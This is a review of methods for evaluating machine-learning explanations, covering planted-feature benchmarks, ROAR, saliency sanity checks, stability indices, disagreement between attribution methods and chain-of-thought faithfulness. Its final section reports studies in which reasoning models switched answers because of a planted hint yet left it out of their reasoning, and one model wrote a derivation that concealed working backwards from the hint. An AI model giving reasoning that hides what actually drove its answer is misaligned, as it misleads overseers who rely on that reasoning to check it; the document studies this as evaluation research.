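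They ran a similar test on beer reviews, assigning labels at random and then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the networks' total attention, barely more than chance. Networks designed to select a rationale first, and classify using only the selected words, picked out the articles almost perfectly. These networks did worse when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and some also selected the uninformative articles in the other half.

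### Newer benchmarks

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on images, time series and tables. For the first two, they generated birds by computer with separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and turned them into silhouettes and into time series that trace each bird's outline. To find the true importance of a part, they removed it and measured how far the network's output fell. The training data included birds with missing parts, so these inputs were not unusual for the network. For tables, they trained a network on a known function of three features and measured the effect of lowering one feature by one step of 0.01.

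They scored each explanation by how far its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Best average | Worst average |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Plain gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |

RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, while DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input. No method did well on all three kinds of data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise reports that no single method dominated its benchmark of synthetic tables.

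The gradient's 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures the effect of a step of 0.01 on a smooth function, which is almost the definition of a slope. The test therefore favours the gradient over methods that measure from a baseline of zero. The known function is a sum of three terms, and the first two are $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2)$ and $0.25\sin(\pi x_2/2)$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, lowering $x_2$ by one step reduces the sum about 45 times as much as lowering $x_1$ does. Measured from zero, however, the first feature contributes 0.5 and the second only 0.18. An explanation that ranked the first feature higher would be right about the contributions but do badly on this benchmark.

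On silhouettes, the ranking of methods depended on the measure used. LIME had the lowest overlap but the best result, 0.93, on a measure of how well the heatmap separates relevant pixels from random ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.51 on that measure, where 0.5 is chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then assigns importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

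These averages don't show how often a method is reliable. For Integrated Gradients on silhouettes, the overlap had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide means many scores were near 0 or 1. The method may have done very well on some images and failed almost completely on others, and a user would want to know how many images were in each group.

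Planted features can also test for false alarms. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes inserting irrelevant text into requests for code and checking whether a version of SHAP gives it little weight. Some of the text is random and some resembles a real requirement. However, text that is irrelevant to the task can still affect the model's output, in which case a high attribution would be correct.

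### Removing features from an ordinary model

Most evaluations use ordinary models and have no ground truth. They rely on erasure tests, which remove the top-ranked features and measure the effect. For images, "removing" a pixel usually means replacing it with the average colour.

Replacing pixels with an average colour produces images unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a standard network that classified 76.7% of photographs correctly. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar. Even a random ranking of pixels would therefore score very well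 on a test that measures how far accuracy drops when the top-ranked pixels are removed.

Their remedy, called *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

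Using artificial data with 4 useful features and 12 useless ones, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the useless features highest, then removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, as if the ranking were good. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then applied ROAR to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three large image datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

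### What retraining changes

ROAR evaluates an explanation by using a retrained network, which differs from the one the explanation described. Suppose a lender's model uses bureau $a$'s utilisation figure and ignores bureau $b$'s, which is nearly identical. A faithful explanation ranks $a$ first. When ROAR deletes $a$, the retrained model uses $b$ and accuracy barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Zhou and colleagues make this objection, and Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their analysis because it intervenes on the model itself.

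Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too, and that removing more and more features should eventually expose a redundant group. This is a reasonable case for treating a large fall as evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model, but a weaker one for using ROAR to rank methods, because a method can score worse for correctly reporting which of two redundant features the model used.

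Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR score, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so can't add information about the model. One kind of blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. Both also improved scores on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR.

The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed area more compact. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same size, accuracy fell to 28%. A network can fill in scattered holes from neighbouring pixels but can't recover a bird's missing head. Compactness may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended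 to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap with no information about the model can score higher on ROAR than one that identifies exactly what the model uses. Suppose the correct label always equals feature 1, feature 2 is noise, and some badly trained models use feature 2. A faithful explanation of those models highlights feature 2, but it scores badly because deleting that feature doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining. A program that always highlights feature 1, without examining any model, gets a perfect score. ROAR therefore measures mainly how much the highlighted features reveal about the correct label, so the poor results for plain gradients don't establish that gradients misdescribe the network.

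Another solution is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with their birds. The tester can then remove features without replacing the model or giving it inputs unlike its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this kind of training a condition of faithfulness. The solution works only for models trained this way, which excludes most of those already in use.

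### Testing the scores themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how far removal scores can be trusted. They borrowed tests that psychologists use to check whether different examiners and different questionnaires give consistent results. They used one image classifier, four explanation methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

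When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, SHAP or a gradient method scored best, depending on what replaced the pixels. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, which should leave the output unchanged, the edge detector was among the best and that gradient method came last. The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest agreement was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

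Some of that inconsistency could reflect real differences between the methods, since one may describe the network better on frogs and another on ships. The edge detector's success is a more serious problem, because an explanation that ignores the model can be right only by chance. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about all models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of their tests to assess other scores.

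MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, tests a faithfulness score in two ways. The score should hardly change after a small disturbance that leaves the prediction the same, and it should change clearly after a disruptive one. A score that fails either test is unreliable. But a score with a constant error could pass both, and Hedström and colleagues accept that, without ground truth, the tests can establish only that a score behaves consistently, not that it measures faithfulness.

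To test whether a score measures faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know which explanations are faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing a language model's factual knowledge, so that the tester knows which explanations fit the edited model. A good score should rate those explanations above unfaithful ones, which random guessing would do half the time. None of the seven scores tested beat 50% on every task with both models. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, none was significantly better than chance. Some scores did better on particular tasks, so a tester who must use one should first check it on cases similar to the intended ones.

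### One explanation method, many models

A method's results can also vary with the model it explains. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, applied a single gradient-based method to eight models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The method highlights the links that mattered most to a classification. Guo and colleagues masked the top 10% of links near each item and measured the fall in the model's confidence, then masked the other links and measured how well the prediction survived. They combined the two results into a score out of 100 and subtracted the score for randomly chosen links. Zero therefore means no better than random. These are some of the results:

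| Model | Cora | Citeseer | WikiCS | Elec-Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 24.8 |
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 16.5 |
| GAT | 11.3 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 9.6 |

The explanation method was the same in every test, but its advantage over random links was about 15 times as large for GraphSAGE on WikiCS as for GAT on Citeseer. Averaged across all eight datasets, the advantage ranged from 31.3 for the best model to less than 10 for the worst.

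Explanations can score low without being false. If a model classifies papers mainly by their text, masking links will make little difference, and even a correct ranking of links will barely beat a random one. Masking may also produce unfamiliar inputs, as it does with images. Even so, Guo and colleagues give good reason to run a new test before applying one model's score to another.

### From a count to an estimate

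Suppose a tester draws 100 cases at random from a domain with known answers, and 90 of the explanations are faithful within the tolerance. The best estimate of the method's reliability is 90%, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different count. A standard 95% interval for a proportion (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

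where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96. For 90 out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it runs from 88% to 92%. A perfect 10 out of 10 is still compatible with a reliability of 72%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the tester trained 10 models and explained 10 predictions from each, they may not be, because a method that fails on one prediction may well fail on others from the same model. With $m$ cases per model and a correlation of $\rho$ between cases from the same model, the sample is worth only about

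$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. At a correlation of 0.3, the 100 cases are worth 27, and the interval widens to roughly 73% to 97%. The differences that Guo and colleagues found between models suggest that this correction will often matter. To estimate reliability over a class of models, a tester should therefore train many models and explain a few predictions from each, instead of explaining thousands of predictions from one.

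Even a narrow interval applies only to the population the tester sampled. If all 100 cases came from networks with planted watermarks, the interval applies only to such networks.

### Whether success carries over to ordinary models

The main objection to planted tests is that nobody needs explanations of models with planted watermarks. A network forced to rely on one crude cue may be much easier to explain than one that combines hundreds of weak ones. Early on, Tomsett and colleagues obtained ground truth for some very simple models, but the results gave little indication of what happened with more complex models and data, and they abandoned the approach. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that synthetic tests should complement evaluation in real applications, not replace it.

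Making the planted case more natural tends to make the correct explanation less certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so the birds became more informative about the label as $r$ rose. They derived that, for a network with perfect accuracy, the altered region's Shapley share must be at least $1.5 - r$. The region must therefore receive all the credit when labels are random ($r = 0.5$), at least 70% at $r = 0.8$, and at least 50% when every label is original ($r = 1$). An explanation that gave the region 60% of the credit would be clearly wrong at $r = 0.5$ but could be right at $r = 1$.

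*AttributionLab* (2023) argues for testing explanation methods in artificial settings before deployment. The argument is convincing when a method fails the test. If SHAP can't find a watermark that a network is known to use, a hospital has little reason to expect it to find an unknown artefact in X-rays with a similar network. Success is weaker evidence, because the planted feature may be easier to find than an unknown one.

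A method's reliability on real cases is harder to estimate when fewer of them resemble the planted cases. Suppose a method is 90% reliable on planted cases, and 60% of a lender's real cases are similar enough for that figure to apply. If nothing is known about the other 40%, the method's overall reliability on the lender's cases could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

The test result will apply to more real cases if the tester plants features in the lender's own data, uses the same type of model and training procedure, and makes the cues as subtle as those that cause concern. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before anyone explains the real model. Varying the planted feature also helps, because a method that finds strong and weak cues of several kinds is more likely to find the next one than a method that finds only large watermarks. In their experiments, no method was consistent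 across types of feature. Researchers have also trained language models to hold a secret word, which plants a fact inside the model instead of a cue in its input.

Planted models aren't needed for claims about behaviour, such as the effect of paying down a card, because the lender can test these by rerunning the deployed model. Checking a random sample of such claims would give the lender a confidence interval for their accuracy on the real model and real applicants, without having to show that results from planted models transfer. Planted models are most useful when rerunning the model can't show whether a claim is true, either because removing the feature would create a strange input or because the claim is about the model's internal computation.

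## What stability and agreement between methods show

Tests with planted features use models built for the purpose. With an ordinary network, nobody knows what the outputs actually depend on, so evaluators often check instead whether a method keeps giving the same explanation, or whether several methods agree. These checks are easier to run, but they don't compare an explanation with what the model's output actually depends on.

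### Repeatability and truth

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a test is *reliable* if it gives the same person about the same score each time, and *valid* if it measures what its designers intend. A test that used shoe size to measure adults' intelligence would be reliable but not valid. Because "reliability" here means the share of explanations that are faithful, *repeatability* is a clearer name for the psychometric property.

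Poor repeatability can limit how reliable a method is. Suppose a method uses random sampling, and two runs on the same application give different answers about which problem, if corrected, would lower the score most. Unless there is a tie, at most one answer is right. If two runs contradict each other in 30% of cases, at least half the explanations in those cases are false, so the method's error rate is at least 15%. But if the runs never contradict each other, the error rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

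### The Explanation Reliability Index

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta and colleagues propose an index of repeatability under the small changes that occur in ordinary use. It has four requirements, which they call axioms:

- Slight noise in the input should change the explanation only slightly.
- If two features carry the same information, merging them should leave the explanation consistent.
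- Small updates to the model should produce small changes in the explanation.
- A slight shift in the population of inputs should produce a slight shift in the average explanation.

Let $E(x)$ be the explanation for input $x$, $\tau$ a random change of one of these kinds, and $d$ a distance between explanations. The *drift* and the *Explanation Reliability Index* (ERI) are

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[d\bigl(E(x), E(\tau(x))\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}.$$

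A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. Each kind of change has its own version of the index, and there is another for successive moments in a time series.

With an ordinary distance, the index depends on the units of the score. If a lender starts reporting risk in hundredths of a point, every attribution becomes 100 times as large. A drift of 0.1 becomes 10, and the index falls from 0.91 to 0.09. Cosine distance is unaffected by the change of units because it compares only the proportions between attributions.

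The test for redundant features can also penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the score is $2a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two credit bureaus' identical readings of utilisation, both equal to 1. Each reading contributes 2. The test merges them by deleting $b$ and adding its value to $a$, so $a$ becomes 2 and contributes 4. The test then compares this with $a$'s original contribution of 2. The drift is 2 and the index is 1/3, although both attributions were correct.

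Sengupta and colleagues ran a benchmark on brain recordings, movement data from phones and Norwegian electricity demand. These are some of the drifts for the brain recordings, where higher means less stable:

| Method | Input noise | Redundant features | Next moment in time | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
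| Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.475 | 0.832 |
| Random attributions | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability failures are widespread among popular methods. But the random attributions drifted less over time than SHAP or Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, which makes it doubtful that this version of the index measures anything useful. One of SHAP's drift values for the phone data is −0.2885, but drift is an average distance, which can't be negative. The best results came from a method that Sengupta and colleagues had developed earlier, and they note that its values are all zero by construction.

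A program that gives every applicant the same explanation doesn't drift when noise is added to the input, so its index is a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues included such a program in a separate test. They also measured how well a simple model could predict outcomes from the features that each method ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The constant program scored 1 for stability over time and about 0 for prediction. The method that multiplies the gradient by the input scored 0.21 for stability but 0.87 for prediction.

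They accept that a stable explanation isn't necessarily correct, and present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. However, they also call stability necessary for a useful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the second of those results.

### Sameness and difference

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria that a constant program would fail. Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and $X(z)$ a method's explanation of it. A method is robust if, for suitable tolerances,

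$$d'(z, z') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z), X(z')\bigr) < \delta,$$
$$d'(z, z') > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z), X(z')\bigr) > \delta'.$$

An explanation method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases. The same conditions apply to explanations of whole models.

After checking each method separately, an evaluator compares methods that share a goal. These methods should give the same explanation of the same case, but one method's explanation of a case should not match another's explanation of a very different case. Without the second condition, methods that give the same explanation for every case would count as confirming each other.

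Schuster and Boge borrow the reasoning from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Since ground truth is usually missing, they consider consistency the only general way to make explanations more trustworthy. They hold that an explanation that fails these criteria can't be considered reliable, but they don't claim that one that passes must be correct. They leave it to future experiments to establish how closely consistency and correctness are related.

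### Faithful explanations that fail these criteria

An explanation can be correct without meeting these criteria. Suppose a lender's score is the larger of two penalties, one for history and one for utilisation. One applicant has penalties of 3.0 and 2.9, and another has 3.0 and 3.1. The applicants are nearly identical, and so are their scores, 3.0 and 3.1. The plain gradient gives all the weight to history for the first applicant and all of it to utilisation for the second. It is right both times, because slightly changing the smaller penalty does not change the score. An explanation that split the weight equally for both applicants would be more stable but wrong about both.

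Similar models can also need different explanations, as with the two near-equal models that ranked the credit bureaus in opposite orders. A changed explanation therefore counts against a method only if the behaviour it describes stayed the same. Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?*, tested feature rankings on diabetes data after swapping some of the values, and found all but one method sensitive to the change. But swapping 4% of the data cut one neural network's accuracy from 74% to 57%, so the rankings may have changed because the network was now handling the data badly.

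The difference condition has simpler exceptions. If a score is a weighted sum, the gradient is exactly right as an explanation even though it is the same list of weights for every applicant. Schuster and Boge allow a looser version of the condition, which only limits the probability that different cases get similar explanations, and they would relax the limit further for known exceptions. A weighted sum would need that further relaxation because its probability is 1, but an evaluator would already have to know a good deal about the model to recognise the exception.

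Agreement between methods isn't necessary either. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_2$ has an average of 2. For a case with $X_2 = 2$ and a model that has learned the formula perfectly, three methods give $X_2$ three different values:

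| Method | Value for $X_2$ | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | The output rises by 1 for each extra unit |
| Gradient times input | 2 | The output is 2 higher than it would be at $X_2 = 0$ |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | 0 | The output is the same as it would be at the average $X_2$ |

All three values are correct. Schuster and Boge require methods to share a goal before they are compared, but their example of a shared goal, explaining an individual decision, applies to all three. Sarpong and Commey observe that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions.

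Comparing methods is more informative when they estimate different quantities but can each support or contradict the same claim. For the refused loan applicant, the Shapley values and the effects of single corrections give the short history different numbers, 2 and 4, but both imply that it raised the score. When methods estimate exactly the same quantity, agreement checks little more than the computation, as when KernelSHAP's sampled estimates approach the exact Shapley values.

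### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of whether explanations change when the model does, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input, and checked whether its heatmaps changed. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't show what the network learned.

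Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its sharp, attractive pictures hardly changed even when the whole network was random. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

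In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of pictures could explain guided backpropagation's failure. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their correct heatmaps would look much the same. They designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Heatmaps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both objects. This was true of both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

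Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between heatmaps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which the test counts as an excellent result. A program that coloured pixels at random would pass.

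They also explain why a faithful heatmap should change only partly when the later layers of a network are randomised. If the early layers ignore the lake in a photograph, the later layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. In their own occlusion test, which blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. Occlusion tests have weaknesses too, so this doesn't show that guided backpropagation is faithful, but it shows that a poor result on the randomisation test isn't enough to reject a method.

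The basic idea still holds despite these criticisms. A method that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, can't explain it. A randomisation test can detect such a method when the task is suitable, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, looked for explanations that change when the model's behaviour doesn't. They took a network that read handwritten digits and made a second one for images in which every pixel value was lower by 1. If a unit in the first layer computes $w^{\top}x + b$ and the shift is $m$, changing $b$ to $b - w^{\top}m$ cancels the shift:

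$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b.$$

The two networks then give the same output for every digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different ones. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat, so that multiplying the gradient by the input would make the cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

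Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was a black image instead of zero, because the value for black shifted with the rest of the data. It failed again when the shift was a chequered pattern, because a baseline of one uniform colour can't match that pattern. Applying the same pattern to the baseline would have restored the original attributions.

The result for Integrated Gradients is less damaging than it first seems. The baseline of zero meant a black image in the original data and a white one in the shifted data, so the two heatmaps compared the digit with different images. The same thing can happen with a loan score. Suppose the score is 0.05 times the utilisation percentage, and an applicant is at 90%. With a baseline of zero, utilisation receives 4.5 points. If the lender instead records utilisation as the excess over 30% and adds 1.5 to the formula, the score is unchanged but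 utilisation receives 3 points. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the applicant with someone at 0% utilisation and the second with someone at 30%.

Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. The test is still useful for warning people who accept a software default of zero without checking what zero represents.

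### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, their order and the direction of each feature's effect.

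Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires those features to be in the same positions. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when both scored segments of the image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

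Some of these measures need a comparison with chance. One dataset had only seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two lists of five features drawn from those seven share at least three, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. The researchers judged that 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that the person didn't know how to resolve the conflict. This is good evidence that practitioners lack a sound procedure, but it doesn't show that the explanations were false. In the loan example, the delinquency and the inquiries have the two largest Shapley values, while history and utilisation have the two largest single-correction effects. Both lists are correct, but feature agreement for the top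 two is zero because they have no features in common.

The pattern of disagreement supports this more charitable reading. In the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on one of the datasets and attributed it mainly to some methods measuring sensitivity while others measure contributions.

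*GRANITE* (2026) describes a search for regions of the input space where explanations agree. It traces disagreement to interactions between features and to how methods fill in missing features. In the loan model, Shapley values and single-correction effects agree for applicants with a long credit history. A user doesn't need to choose between the two explanations for these applicants, although both methods could still make the same error.

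### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can raise the probability that a claim is true if the methods don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim about a model, such as "the delinquency raised this score", is as likely to be true as false before anyone tests it. Two methods each affirm 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If one method affirms the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 80%. If both do, Bayes' rule gives

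$$\Pr(T \mid A_1, A_2) = \frac{\Pr(A_1, A_2 \mid T)}{\Pr(A_1, A_2 \mid T) + \Pr(A_1, A_2 \mid \text{not } T)},$$

where $T$ means that the claim is true and $A_1$ and $A_2$ mean that the methods affirm it. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel.

| Relation between the methods | Both affirm a true claim | Both affirm a false claim | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
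| Independent errors | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| The second always copies the first | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The methods must be independent among true claims and among false claims separately, because two accurate methods will often agree just by both being right. If independent methods of equal accuracy disagree about the claim, the probability that it is true returns to 50%.

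Explanation methods can share errors for several reasons. Some are the same calculation under different names. Adebayo and colleagues note that three methods are equivalent on a common type of network when the baseline is zero and the units have no bias terms: gradient times input, one version of DeepLIFT, and one version of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output back through the network in shares. Agreement among the three then adds no evidence beyond a single result. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide segments of a photograph, so a network's odd reaction to damaged images could mislead both. SHAP and Integrated Gradients share the weakness behind the first impossibility theorem, so both would give utilisation +2 in the earlier example where paying down the card raised the score.

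Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Such training might make the model simpler and its explanations more accurate, but that would need separate testing, because agreement was one of the training goals.

Researchers can measure how often two methods share errors by testing both on models with planted features. If each method supports 20 of 100 false claims and their errors are independent, both would support about 4 of the same claims. An overlap of 12 would match the middle row of the table.

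Even independent methods give weak evidence if a user tries many and reports only those that agree. Suppose six methods have the accuracy described above and independent errors. At least two will affirm a false claim 34% of the time, whereas two methods chosen in advance will both affirm it 4% of the time. At least two of the six will affirm a true claim almost every time. A claim that at least two of the six affirm is therefore 74% likely to be true, compared with 80% for a claim affirmed by a single method chosen in advance. A report of agreement should state how many methods the user tried and what the others found.

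## Explanations of language models

Explanations of language models are often paragraphs of English. Some are the model's own written reasoning, and others are descriptions that a second model writes after reading the first model's internal activity. Whereas an attribution contains the same kind of claim about every feature, a paragraph can contain several kinds, about the prompt, the computation or what the model would otherwise have done. A method may be reliable for some kinds of claim and not for others. Researchers also draw circuits, which are explanations in the form of diagrams.

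### The hint test

People who read a chain of thought as an explanation take it to claim that these steps led to the answer. The usual check plants a cause in the prompt:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

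If a hint in the prompt causes a model to switch its answer, reasoning that never mentions the hint has left out a cause. Testers can use hints on models already in use because hints, unlike planted watermarks, don't require special training of the model.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also describes a trigonometry problem given with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would give 4.

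*Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for newer models, counting acknowledgements in the reasoning separately from those in the final answer. It singles out these five:

| Model | Acknowledged in the reasoning | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

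DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is 39% in one study and 95.5% in the other. *Lie to Me* cautions that the studies used different questions, hints and classifiers for deciding what counts as an acknowledgement, so neither figure is a general rate for the model. A classifier that accepts any mention of the hint, for example, will produce a higher rate than one that requires the model to admit relying on it. The gap between the columns is easier to interpret because both come from the same test. Someone who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers, for example, would never have learned about the hint.

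Chance can also distort the count. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions but would have switched on 20 of them without the hint, because it picks its answers partly at random. If it acknowledges the hint in 60 of the other 80 cases and in none of these 20, the test reports 60% when the true rate is 75%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced this problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by asking each question five times with the hint and five times without, and keeping only the questions on which the model was consistent in at least four of the five.

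### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step did no work.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the stated steps. Suppose a model is adding the sides of a triangle, and the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies 32 without mentioning that line breaks this condition.
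- *Completeness*: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- *Soundness*: the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness should not be one of the four conditions for faithfulness if a faithful explanation is one that is true of the model. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

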